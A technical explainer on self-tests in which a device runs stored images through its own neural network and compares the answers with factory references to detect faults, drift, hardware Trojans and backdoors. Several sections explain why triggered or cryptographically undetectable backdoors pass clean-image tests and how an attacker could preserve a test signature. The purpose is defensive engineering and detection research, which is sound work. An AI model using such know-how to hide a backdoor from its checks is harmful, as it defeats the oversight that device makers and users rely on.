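# Built-in self-tests with stored images for detecting backdoored or degraded neural networks in deployed devices

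## How a device tests its neural network with stored images

A built-in self-test (BIST) is a test that a device runs on itself, using inputs and expected responses that it stores or generates. Engineers put such tests into aircraft electronics, cars, medical devices and computer chips. A device that recognises images with a neural network can have one too. Its maker stores a few images in the device, along with the answers a healthy copy of the network gives. At startup, the device runs the images through its own network and compares the results with the stored answers. If an answer has changed, the device raises an alarm. The test is meant to detect changes to the network caused by faults, ageing or tampering since the device left the factory.

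### Self-tests in ordinary electronics

A self-test needs a stimulus, a response and something to compare the response with. A cryptographic hardware module, for example, encrypts a fixed message with a fixed key and checks the result against the correct ciphertext, which it holds in memory. Mozilla's *VE 09*, a page of compliance notes on the older US government standard FIPS 140-2, reproduces the rule that a module must run such known-answer tests when it powers up and let an operator repeat them on demand. NIST, the US standards institute, still includes self-test requirements for cryptographic algorithms in its guidance for the successor standard.

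Recent server processors test their own circuits in a similar way. Intel supplies files of test patterns for a feature called In-Field Scan, which applies a subset of the company's factory tests to one processor core at a time. (Intel calls these files "test images", but they contain circuit patterns, not pictures.) A scan takes less than 200 milliseconds per core. A separate test of the core's caches and data arrays takes less than 5 milliseconds and needs no stored patterns, because a dedicated module in each core runs it. The Linux kernel documentation's *In-Field Scan* page lists the possible results as pass, fail and untested. An "untested" result would be useful in any self-test, because a test that didn't finish doesn't show that the device is healthy. The same page warns that the core does no other work during a scan.

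A startup test can detect damage that occurred while the device was off or loading its software. Later damage can't be detected until the next periodic test, or until a technician starts a test by hand. Medical devices commonly run a thorough test at power-up and a shorter one at intervals during use.

### What the network computes

An image classifier passes an image's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers set during training, and adds up the products. The last layer produces a number for each class, called the class score, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Accuracy is the share of images whose predicted label is correct.

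Small devices usually store each weight in 8 to 16 bits to save memory and energy. A fault that flips one of these bits can be trivial or serious, depending on the bit's position. An 8-bit weight, for example, can take 256 values. Flipping its lowest bit moves the weight by one step, while flipping its highest bit moves it by 128 steps, half the range.

Most of the arithmetic runs on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to run neural networks quickly. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes accelerators as highly parallel machines that follow a fixed schedule of operations. The weights of a large network do not fit on such a chip, so the device stores them in separate memory and sends them to the accelerator over a bus. A correct answer depends on the memory, the bus and the accelerator all working.

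A hypothetical camera sorts traffic signs into 43 classes, all equally common where it operates. It takes colour images of 48 by 48 pixels, spends 2 milliseconds on each, and, when healthy, labels 95% of them correctly. If it gave the same answer for every image, it would be right about 2.3% of the time, or one time in 43.

### How a deployed network goes wrong

DRAM, the most common kind of computer memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away and has to be refreshed periodically. *Special Session* (2021), a paper on the reliability of AI hardware, describes how this leakage produces wrong bits, which lead to wrong classifications. Wear also causes errors. *A Self-Test Framework for Detecting Fault-induced Accuracy Drop in Neural Network Accelerators* (Meng, Hosseini and Yang, 2021) lists several ageing processes in conventional memory. It also notes that in newer memories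 that store a weight as an electrical resistance, the stored value can drift from the one written.

Outside disturbances can do the same damage in an instant. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) used a small coil to fire single electromagnetic pulses at a commercial accelerator. The accelerator ran three image classifiers, whose normal accuracy on 512 test images was between 71% and 78%. At a sensitive spot on the chip, between 18% and 31% of pulses, depending on the network and the timing, pushed accuracy below 5%. Accuracy stayed that low until the researchers reloaded the network, while the software kept returning answers normally and reported no error. Pulses that struck while the network was loaded but idle also caused the collapse, so checking the weights at loading time would have been too early to detect it. The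 experiment tested a single unit and involved no malicious circuit.

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier in a proton beam and fed it images from a fixed pool of ten, all of which it had labelled correctly beforehand. In one block of 100 images, the first 61 answers were right. The other 39 were all "bird", although the pool contained no bird. The program kept running and returned an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The system log showed nothing relevant, the power readings were in their usual range, and the device had passed a memory test just before the block. Only the comparison with known answers exposed the radiation-induced fault. Memon and colleagues suggest periodically running inputs with known answers as a safeguard, though they did not evaluate one.

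This kind of failure is easy to detect with stored images. If the example camera identified every image as the same sign, any two test images with different expected answers would reveal the problem, because a single answer cannot match both.

People can also change a network on purpose. Lee and colleagues review work in which small changes to the weights dramatically altered a network's predictions. They also cover hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuitry. Most companies buy parts of a chip's design and send the finished design to an outside factory, and a Trojan can enter at either point. It may leak data, drain the battery or corrupt results. A Trojan that acts only rarely can go undetected in the normal tests after manufacture.

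A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a network give wrong answers in response to a trigger, which is an input pattern or condition such as a particular mark in the picture. A backdoor can be in the weights or in the hardware. *Evil from Within* (2023) demonstrated a hardware backdoor, or Trojan, in a commercial accelerator that made a traffic-sign recogniser give wrong answers when the trigger appeared in the image.

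For a self-test, the difference between a backdoor and a general loss of accuracy matters more than the difference between accident and malice. NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks on training that degrade a model on all samples from backdoor attacks, which affect a small set of targets. The usual performance measures, such as accuracy, tend to show general degradation. If a fault raises the share of signs the example camera misreads from 5% to 40%, a handful of stored images has a good chance of including some whose answers have changed. A backdoored camera may still read 95% of clean images (ordinary images without a trigger) correctly, so it can pass a test made up of them.

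### The test from recording to alarm

Meng and colleagues describe the basic procedure, which begins before the device ships. On healthy hardware, the maker runs each chosen test image through the exact network that the device will use, including its low-precision weights, and records the output as the reference answer. Engineers often call this the "golden" output. Laboratory work on faults uses the same idea. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), each image is first run without any fault, and the output is the golden reference for the runs with injected faults.

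A reference answer need not be correct. Suppose the healthy example camera reads a picture of an 80 km/h sign as 60, so the reference answer is 60. If the camera later reads the same picture as 80, the test should raise an alarm even though 80 is correct, because something in the device has changed. The maker therefore doesn't need correct labels for the test images, but does need good reason to believe that the reference device is healthy. If that device already contains a fault or a Trojan, the recorded answers will make the damage look normal.

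The images and reference answers then go into the device's memory, where they take up space, and running them adds to startup time. To run the test, the device loads its network as it would for normal work and feeds in the stored images, which should pass through the same weights, accelerator and software as live pictures. If a camera kept a second copy of its weights for testing, the test would not check the copy it uses to read signs. Stored images bypass the lens and sensor, so a dirty lens or failing sensor needs a separate check.

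In the version by Meng and colleagues, a device counts as faulty if the predicted label of any test image changes. Otherwise it keeps running until the next test. Sets of only 5 to 20 images caught most of the altered networks, even when just 0.01% to 0.1% of the weights or weight bits were corrupted. A device that fails runs more stored images to estimate the type and severity of the fault. This second stage was much less reliable and identified the right type about 60% of the time. Meng and colleagues tested two networks that sorted small pictures into ten classes. They used software to simulate random bit flips, flips of the most significant bit and gradual drift of the weights, but did not test Trojans or backdoors with triggers.

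Labels are the simplest output to compare. *AI Eye Charts* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024) surveys 13 methods for choosing or making test images, some of which compare class scores or the output of an inner layer instead. In the pulse experiments, Kučerák and colleagues recorded one form of collapse in which about 23% of images still received the label that the healthy network had given them. A test that compared only the label of a single image could therefore have passed a ruined network, so they recommend using several reference images or comparing scores.

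An alarm should lead to some action. Kučerák and colleagues restored normal accuracy after every such collapse by reloading the network. Their laboratory software confirmed each reload with a small self-test, which classified one reference image and compared the result with a stored output before the next trial could start. Memon and colleagues propose escalating responses. After a failed known-answer check, the device first reloads the network or reconfigures the accelerator, and it takes stronger measures only if the refreshed system fails again. Reloading will not fix a permanent defect or a Trojan in the chip. For the traffic-sign camera, the sensible last step is to switch off sign recognition and tell the driver.

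### Why a designer may settle for testing answers

A test with stored images checks the network's answers instead of examining individual circuits, which has practical advantages. Porsia and colleagues point out that conventional BIST adds hardware and has to halt the application while it runs, whereas test images run through the network itself. Meng and colleagues add that the standard way of testing a memory cell, writing a value and reading it back, destroys the weight stored there. A company that buys its accelerator may also be unable to inspect the weights directly. The accelerator in the pulse experiments gave its users no way to read the loaded weights back, so they could check only its answers.

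Another reason, this one of principle, is that many circuit faults do no harm. *Yield Loss Reduction and Test of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) bases a factory test on this fact. The test looks first for arithmetic units that would cause large errors, then for units with faults only in the low-order bits, and it tolerates a limited proportion of the latter. Measurements on real hardware also support this reasoning. Memon and colleagues cite a neutron-beam campaign by Agiakatsikas and colleagues with 5,985 runs of an image classifier. In 2,886 runs, the numerical output was wrong but the predicted label was still right. Only 46 runs ended in a wrong label, and 89 crashed. A test that failed the chip whenever the numerical output changed would have raised more than sixty alarms for each misclassification it caught. Where the rest of the system uses only the label, as a speed-limit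 display does, a designer can reasonably have the test check only the label.

The weak point of this argument is that a fault can be harmless for the stored images and harmful for others. Experience with processors in service suggests caution. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) discusses system-level tests, lasting up to several hours, for faulty chips that factory tests missed. Several times these tests seemed comprehensive because they were finding fewer and fewer bad chips, and then further testing found many more. By comparison, testing the example camera on ten images takes 20 milliseconds. A pass shows that the camera still gives its healthy answers on those ten images. Whether the designer can infer that it will also read signs on the road correctly depends on what kind of change they are worried about and how the ten images were chosen.

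## Deciding which changes the test must catch

A designer has to decide which changes a set of test images must catch before judging the set. A useful way to sort these changes is by their effect on clean images at the time of the test. A worn memory cell or a hardware Trojan may corrupt every output, or may leave the outputs for all the stored images unchanged. A loss of accuracy may be constant across all inputs, confined to one class, gradual or intermittent. A backdoored network may give wrong outputs only when a trigger is present. An alteration can also move from one group to another, as when a Trojan that has been inactive for a year starts to corrupt every output.

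### Changed answers and lost accuracy

Researchers usually report damage to a network as an accuracy drop, the fall in percentage points in the share of images classified correctly. The relevant measure for a self-test is the change rate, *d*, the share of ordinary inputs on which the altered device's answer differs from a healthy device's.

Suppose that, out of every 100 signs, an altered example camera misreads 8 that it used to read correctly, correctly reads 3 that it used to misread, and swaps one wrong answer for another on 1 more. Its accuracy falls 5 points, from 95% to 90%, but the change rate *d* is 12%. The change rate is never smaller than the accuracy drop, so the designer can treat a published accuracy drop as the minimum share of answers that changed. The change rate also can't exceed the sum of the two error rates (here 5% plus 10%), because two different answers to the same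 image can't both be right.

### A constant loss across all inputs

A constant loss is the easiest to catch, because the more harm it does, the more likely it is to set off an alarm. If a fault raises the share of signs the example camera misreads from 5% to 40%, *d* is at least 35%, and ten images picked at random would include a changed answer about 99% of the time. A fault that changes one answer in 200 would escape the same test about 95% of the time, but it would cause at most one extra misreading per 200 signs.

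The number of faulty parts in a chip does not reliably predict how many of the network's answers will change. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) describes 210 injections of hardware faults, none of them Trojans, into an accelerator running ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. Without faults, the network correctly classified 75.5% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Accuracy fell as faults spread to more of the accelerator's multipliers, whatever wrong value they produced. Faults in some multipliers reduced accuracy much more than faults in others, with no clear pattern. The effect also depends on which bit is wrong. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on locating faults inside accelerators, notes that errors in low-order bits often have a negligible effect on accuracy. A chip with a permanent defect of this sort may pass a label test for years.

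The effect of a hardware Trojan also depends on where it sits. Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025), in *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, simulated Trojans in accelerators for three small networks: MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and GhostNet. The networks read grey-scale pictures from GTSRB, a German collection with 43 classes of traffic sign, and from a subset with ten kinds of speed-limit sign. Without a Trojan, they misclassified between 4% and 9% of the pictures. Sun and colleagues altered one processing element at a time and counted the errors while the Trojan was active:

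| Part of the network with the Trojan | What the part does | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Classification layer | Picks the class with the highest score | 100% |
| ReLU6 layers | Limit values to the range 0 to 6 | 68–91% |
| Max-pooling layers, centre of the picture | Keep the largest value in each small patch | 16–35% |
| Max-pooling layers, edges of the picture | The same, where there is rarely a sign | 8–12% |
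| Convolution, batch-normalisation and fully connected layers | Multiply values by weights or other stored numbers | 4–14% |

Any test image that the healthy network read correctly would reveal an active Trojan in the classification layer. Trojans in the ReLU6 layers increased the error rate by at least 59 percentage points, so two or three images would probably be enough to detect them. Trojans in the layers of the last row never added more than 5 points, so a small test would often miss them. Missing them would do little harm, since the network would still read nearly all signs as before. All these Trojans leave the accelerator working normally until something activates them, so the figures apply to a startup test only if the Trojan is already active when the test runs.

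### A loss confined to one class

A serious fault can have a small change rate if it affects only one class. If the example camera misread every stop sign and nothing else, *d* would be one in 43, or about 2.3%. Ten images picked at random from ordinary traffic would contain no stop sign about four times in five, and the camera would then pass.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, simulated hardware Trojans with this effect. Their largest network, ResNeXt29, classified CIFAR-10 pictures. With one Trojan, accuracy on the chosen class was 69.5 points lower than on the same accelerator without it, and with another it was 78.6 points lower. Accuracy on the other classes fell by only 1.7 points on average. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test pictures in each class, so the drops in overall accuracy work out to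 about 8.5 and 9.4 points.

In a second network, ResNet18, accuracy on one chosen class dropped by 50.6 points, from about 98% to 47.3%. On another class it dropped by 65 points to 32%.

Although Xu and colleagues call the chosen class the trigger, its pictures are ordinary, so clean test images can expose the change if the maker has stored some from that class. One random picture from the affected class would have received a different label at least 69.5% of the time with the first ResNeXt29 Trojan and at least 78.6% with the second. One picture per class is therefore a reasonable minimum for the example camera, with several for stop signs and other signs that are dangerous to misread.

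In the study's smallest network, which classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a Trojan aimed at class 6 raised accuracy on class 9 by 14.3 points. A test that scored answers against the correct labels would have recorded this as an improvement, whereas one that compared them with reference answers would have counted each newly correct answer as a change.

### Losses that grow over time

A gradual loss starts with a small change rate and may end with a very large one. Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues (*Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, 2026) built six hardware Trojans that lower accuracy over time and tested them on a programmable chip running LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Accuracy fell by up to 83.6 points, to as little as 15.2%, which implies a healthy accuracy of about 98.8%. According to *Hidden Weaknesses*, IEEE's summary of this work, the Trojans are hard to detect because early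 on they are inactive or cause only a tiny drift in accuracy. Ageing can cause a similar decline without any attacker.

A startup test would pass at first and fail later. Once accuracy had fallen by 83.6 points, a single random image would raise the alarm at least five times in six, but the device would have been giving wrong answers for some time. The designer therefore needs to decide how much accuracy the device may lose before the first alarm, and choose images that can detect that loss.

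Repeating the test daily helps here, even with the same images, because the network changes between tests and each new change may alter its answer to another image. Repetition does not help detect a constant fault, because if the ten images miss it on Monday, they will miss it every day that week. The device should always compare its answers with those recorded at the factory. If it compared today's class scores with yesterday's and tolerated small differences, a slow decline could pass every test.

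### Losses that come and go, or start later

A startup test lasts a fraction of a second, and a fault may be absent at that moment. For example, a fault that appears only when the chip is warm won't affect a test run while the chip is cold. Besides the collapses caused by electromagnetic pulses, Kučerák and colleagues describe a class of minor changes in accuracy. Some of these may affect only the answer the chip is computing when the pulse arrives, leaving nothing for a later test to find.

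The collapses lasted until the network was reloaded, so a test at startup may miss them. Starting the device loads a fresh copy of the network, which can remove the corruption before the test runs. A driver who restarts a misbehaving camera may then see it pass the test and work normally, and never learn what went wrong. To catch such a fault, the device has to run its test images during operation, before anything reloads the network.

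Deliberate changes can also have a delayed effect. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) demonstrated hardware Trojans that were inactive during a design check and lowered accuracy afterwards. A startup test can likewise miss a change that takes effect only after the test has run.

The chance of catching an intermittent fault depends on how often it is active. Suppose a fault is active 1% of the time, at random, and the test images always reveal it when it is active. One test has a 1% chance of catching it, and 100 tests at unrelated times have a 63% chance. Running the same ten images again is useful in this case because the device may be in a different state.

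### Why clean images cannot reveal a purely triggered backdoor

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict definition of a backdoor, in which unexpected behaviour appears "if and only if" a specific trigger is present. A network that fits this definition exactly behaves correctly on clean images, so a stored-image test cannot detect the backdoor unless one of its images contains the trigger.

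Let *f(x)* be the label that the healthy network gives to an image *x*, and *g(x)* the label that the altered network gives to it. If *g(x) = f(x)* for every clean image, a test that compares labels on clean images cannot detect the alteration, however many images the maker stores. Storing more images improves the odds of detection only if the alteration changes the labels of some clean images, even if only one in 1,000.

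The limit applies to tests that compare predicted labels on clean images. A backdoor could leave all those labels unchanged and still alter the class scores or the outputs of an inner layer. Images designed to be sensitive to small weight changes may also get different labels when ordinary images don't. A Trojan in the chip can still evade these methods if the accelerator computes exactly what a healthy one does until the trigger appears. Detecting triggered behaviour therefore requires checks beyond the clean test images.

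Even a large set of odd or artificial images may fail to reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor such that no one without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. This holds even for a tester who runs both versions on as many inputs as time allows. The proof shows that such backdoors are possible but doesn't establish how often they occur in real devices.

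*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) uses a still stricter definition, under which no efficient method can tell a backdoored network from a clean one even with full access to its weights. That definition assumes the inspector has no trusted original for comparison, but a device maker usually has one and can check directly whether the stored weights have changed.

Attackers have reason to preserve a network's accuracy on clean images, since buyers test networks with ordinary data before using them. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, pointed out that a trigger resembling ordinary data would be easy to find in testing and would reduce accuracy on that data. An attacker therefore does better with a trigger that ordinary data doesn't contain. Liu and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks on handwritten digits. The networks responded to the trigger 99.2% of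 the time, but their average accuracy on 10,000 ordinary digits was 97.77%, against 97.97% for a clean network, a difference of 20 digits.

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) listed the stealth of backdoors among the main obstacles to detecting them by measuring accuracy. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme, still describes backdoors as dormant in normal testing until the trigger appears.

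Reese and colleagues also found that networks can acquire similar weaknesses by accident. For instance, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A self-test cannot flag it, because the healthy copy that supplied the reference answers has the same weakness.

### Why many backdoors still change a few answers

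In practice, few backdoors fit the definition perfectly. A network uses many of the same weights for triggered and clean images, so a change that creates the backdoor can disturb other answers. Wang and colleagues observed that one family of backdoors, which works through particular neurons, can't avoid side effects on others. They measured accuracy on clean images for four networks with a different family of backdoors, and for clean networks with the same training setup:

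| Task and dataset | Clean network | Backdoored network | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.88% | 98.54% | 0.34 points |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 96.83% | 96.51% | 0.32 points |
| Faces of 1,283 people (YouTube Face) | 98.14% | 97.50% | 0.64 points |
| Faces of 65 people (PubFig) | 98.31% | 95.69% | 2.62 points |

The trigger worked at least 97% of the time in all four. The largest drop amounts to 17 faces in a test set of only 650 pictures.

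More recent measurements cover a similar range. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put backdoors into three simpler kinds of image classifier, none of them a neural network. The change in accuracy on clean images ranged from a gain of 0.15 points to a loss of 3.3, while the triggers worked at least 96% of the time. Training on wrongly labelled images, which plants no backdoor, lowered one classifier's accuracy by 7 points but another's by less than 1. The size of a drop therefore doesn't show whether a backdoor is present. *Evil from Within* demonstrated a hardware backdoor that left clean images correctly classified, but it also cites earlier minimal backdoors that could lower test accuracy by up to 15%.

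A self-test can use these side effects only if the backdoor arrived after the reference answers were recorded, because an older backdoor won't change any of them. If someone later replaced a healthy network with a backdoored one, the share of answers that changed may be larger than the drop in accuracy. For the traffic-sign networks of Wang and colleagues, accuracy dropped by 0.32 percentage points and the two networks' error rates add up to 6.66%, so the share of changed answers must lie between those figures. A test with ten random images would have caught the replacement between 3% and 50% of the time. Some of the changed answers would reflect ordinary variation, because two clean networks from separate training runs also disagree on some images.

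The maker also cannot easily guess which clean images a backdoor will affect. Wang and colleagues found that the new errors did not consistently lean towards the attacker's chosen label across networks, and a search for errors that did so consistently failed on their backdoored traffic-sign network.

### Writing the requirement

The designer can now write down the test's requirements. For the example camera, the test might have to raise an alarm when at least 20% of all answers have changed, or when the camera misreads more than half the signs in any class listed as dangerous. It might also have to repeat every few minutes while the car is running, to catch faults that begin after startup. The designer should also state in the requirements that the test does not cover purely triggered backdoors, so that an assessor knows to ask for other checks.

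The table below gives the expected result of a startup test that compares predicted labels on clean test images.

| Type of change | Effect on clean images during the test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Large constant loss | Many answers change | Alarm, even with a few images |
| Small constant loss | Few answers change | Usually a pass |
| Loss confined to one class | Answers change mainly in that class | Alarm likely if the set includes several images of the class; otherwise usually a pass |
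| Gradual loss | Few or no answers change at first, many later | Pass at first, alarm later |
| Intermittent loss | Answers change only while the fault is active | Pass unless the fault is active during the test |
| Loss that starts after the test | None yet | Pass; a later test may raise an alarm |
| Triggered backdoor with side effects | A small share of answers changes | Usually a pass; an alarm doesn't identify the cause |
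| Purely triggered backdoor | None | Pass, however many images the device stores |
| Any constant change already present when the maker recorded the reference answers | None relative to the reference answers | Pass |

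## Choosing what to compare and when to raise an alarm

The table above assumes the test compares predicted labels with reference answers. The device could instead count how many test images the network labels correctly, or compare something more detailed than a label. The choice affects which small changes trigger the alarm and how often a healthy device triggers it.

### Correct answers or unchanged answers

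To count correct answers, the device needs the true label of each test image, and it raises an alarm when the network gets too few of them right. The altered camera from the previous section shows how this rule can disagree with a comparison against reference answers. For every 100 signs, the camera's answers break down like this:

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
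| **Right before** | 87 | 8 |
| **Wrong before** | 3 | 2 (one of them a new wrong answer) |

In the accuracy drop, newly right answers cancel newly wrong ones. In the change rate, they add up:

- accuracy drop = (right to wrong) − (wrong to right) = 8 − 3 = 5 points
- change rate *d* = (right to wrong) + (wrong to right) + (wrong to a different wrong answer) = 8 + 3 + 1 = 12%

None of these shares can be negative, so *d* is never smaller than the drop. The two differ only because of images that the healthy network gets wrong, and the difference can't exceed twice the healthy error rate, or 10 points for the example camera. A fault that changes half the camera's answers must therefore lower its accuracy by at least 40 points, and either rule would detect it, but a fault that changes 8% of them might not lower accuracy at all.

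*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a real case of such cancellation in a reward model, a language model that scores other models' answers. Compressing the model's weights made 60 decisions worse and 59 better. The number of correct answers fell by only one, or 0.03 percentage points, although 119 of the 2,985 decisions (4%) had changed.

When language models are compressed, the answers that switch from right to wrong are often nearly balanced by those that switch from wrong to right, so accuracy changes little. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Their explanation is that a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily because their two highest-scoring options tend to be nearly tied. In one large model, compression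 changed 13.2% of the wrong answers on a multiple-choice test and 5.0% of the right ones. Across 1,707 comparisons, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that a median of 12% of answers switched, about 5.4 times the median change in accuracy.

These models often had many wrong answers to begin with. A camera that is right 95% of the time has fewer wrong answers that could become right and offset new errors, but image classifiers still have the same problem. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) measured disagreement between image networks and concluded that accuracy alone does not determine how many answers differ.

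For a small self-test, comparing the network's answers with reference answers is therefore better than counting correct answers. Counting is still useful at the factory, where the maker should measure accuracy on a large labelled set before recording the reference answers.

### What the device can compare

The table below lists the main options, with storage figures for the example camera and its 43 classes.

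| What the device compares | What it can reveal | Reference data | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | A changed final answer | 1 byte per image | The network's normal output |
| Order of the top five classes | Changes among the runners-up too | 5 bytes per image | A ranked output |
| All class scores | Any change that reaches the last layer | 43 bytes per image, at 8 bits per score | The scores |
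| Distance between score distributions | The overall shift in the scores, as one number | 43 bytes per image, at 8 bits per score | The scores and a short calculation |
| Output of an inner layer | Changes that later layers might hide | About 37,000 bytes per image for 16 channels at full resolution | The inside of the accelerator or its software |
| Compressed signature | Almost any change in the data it compresses | 4 bytes for the whole test | The same as for that data |

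Eight of the 13 methods that Porsia and colleagues survey compare only predicted labels. Labels are easy to obtain and seldom vary on a healthy device, but a network can be heavily damaged without its label changing. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* simulated random single-bit faults, not Trojans, in an accelerator's registers. Some faults had no effect on the output because the accelerator discards bits when it rounds and clips its results. Others changed only the scores. In a simple network for handwritten digits, faults in the most vulnerable registers changed the label about 25% of the time. In a more robust network for the same digits, the highest rate of label changes was about 2.5%, but faults changed only the scores at rates of the same order of magnitude in both networks. Comparing scores would have exposed many faults in the robust network that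 a label test missed.

The ranking of the classes also contains information that the label lacks. Porsia and colleagues describe a 2020 test by Q. Liu and colleagues that ran 60 images on two small networks with simulated weight drift and random errors. Except for comparing the top class alone, every comparison tried had a detection rate above 94%, including checking for changes in the top five classes.

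A distance measure, commonly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, combines many small score differences into one number. If the healthy network gives class *i* the probability *pᵢ* and the network under test gives it *qᵢ*, the divergence is the sum of *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) over all classes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the healthy camera gives a sign a 70% probability of being a 60 and 30% of being an 80, and a fault shifts these to 55% and 45%. The label is still 60, but the divergence rises from 0 to 0.047. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) uses a comparison of this kind to test a network with a single image.

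Later layers can mask an error, so a test is less likely to miss it if it checks values inside the network. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes an accelerator that tests its grid of multipliers whenever it loads a new block of weights. It runs four test inputs through the grid and checks the grid's output. In simulations of permanent circuit faults, four inputs could not expose every possible defect, but a pass showed with very high certainty that the grid would process the current block correctly. This check needs extra circuitry in the accelerator, so a company that buys a finished chip can't add it.

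Comparing scores makes sense even in a device that uses only the label, if the designer wants early warning of ageing or if the network is so robust that labels hardly ever change. However, it causes more alarms for harmless faults.

### How a signature can match by accident

Conventional chip self-tests produce too many outputs to store, so the chip compresses them. A signature register mixes each output in turn with the bits it already holds and ends with a short number called the signature. The device compares only this number with the signature of a healthy chip. An image self-test can do the same with the labels or scores from all its test images.

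Many different sets of outputs lead to the same signature, so a damaged device can produce wrong outputs and still match, which engineers call aliasing. An *n*-bit register has 2ⁿ possible values, and random errors are about equally likely to produce any of them. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) puts the resulting chance of an accidental match at most at 1 in 2ⁿ for a well-designed register. That is 1 in 256 for 8 bits and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits, the typical size.

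Adding up the labels gives much weaker protection. If the camera's output changes from class 12 to 15 on one image and from class 30 to 27 on another, the total stays the same.

The bound also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the signature. An attacker who knows the test may be able to alter the device in a way that preserves the signature, so that the device passes every time. Dubrova and colleagues propose keeping the test inputs unknown until manufacturing is over. The owner can program a key into the finished chip, which derives its test inputs from the key, or a remote system can supply different inputs for each test. The equivalent for a stored-image test is to choose the images after the chip has left the factory.

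A signature also cannot allow for small differences. If one of the 430 scores from ten images changes by a single step, the signature changes too, without showing how small the difference was. Signatures therefore suit labels, or scores from arithmetic that gives exactly the same result every time.

### Why a healthy device can fail

The same neural network can give different answers on different computers, even when none of them is faulty. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) show a borderline image that two Intel processors labelled "Shirt", with a confidence of 0.50000011, and an AMD processor labelled "Coat".

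The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps only one significant digit. It rounds 7 + 4 to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. If it instead starts with 4 − 5 and then adds 7, it gets 6. Processors differ in how they divide up and order the long sums in a neural network.

Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations and found up to 26 different sets of scores for the same network and image. Each of the 64 configurations with ordinary processors repeated its own results exactly. On the 11 with graphics processors, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs. The software on those 11 timed several calculation methods and chose the fastest, which could differ from run to run. The predicted label rarely changed, but a maker who plans to compare scores should record the reference scores on the same hardware and software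 as the product, with the calculation method fixed if possible.

Arithmetic with whole numbers avoids this kind of rounding, but it doesn't guarantee identical results across devices. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network* (alexanderganderson, 2021) reported that Android's tests for accelerator drivers accepted results off by one step, or by three for the MobileNet network. A driver update could therefore change the scores on a phone that is working properly.

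Analogue accelerators, which multiply using electric currents, add their own noise, so the same image can get slightly different scores on each run. Their stored weights also drift with age. Reference scores from one chip may not suit another, so the maker may have to record a set for each device.

Changes to preprocessing, the software that resizes and adjusts an image before the network receives it, can also cause false alarms. If an update changes the resizing method, the network receives different pixel values for the same stored image. Storing preprocessed images avoids this problem, but then the test no longer covers the preprocessing software.

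The most predictable cause of false alarms is a legitimate update to the network. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of replacing a 90% accurate classifier with a 91% accurate one, where the two may disagree on anything from 1% to 19% of inputs. If the device kept the old reference answers, a test with ten random images would raise an alarm between 10% and 88% of the time, if one changed answer is enough to trigger it, even though the update was an improvement. Each new version of the network therefore needs its own reference answers, and the device should check that the version numbers match before it runs the test.

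### Setting a tolerance from healthy devices

To set a tolerance, the maker runs the test images many times on several healthy devices, at the temperatures, supply voltages and driver versions expected in use. The tolerance should be larger than the differences between these runs and smaller than the differences that harmful faults cause. If the two ranges overlap, no tolerance will separate them, and the maker needs other images or another output to compare.

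The same measurements help in choosing images for label tests. If no score on a healthy device differs from its reference value by more than *t*, the gap between an image's top two scores can shrink by at most 2*t*. An image with a gap larger than 2*t* will therefore always keep its label on a healthy device. If scores can be off by three steps, for example, the gap should be at least seven. But images with narrow gaps react to small faults, so the maker has to balance stable labels against sensitivity.

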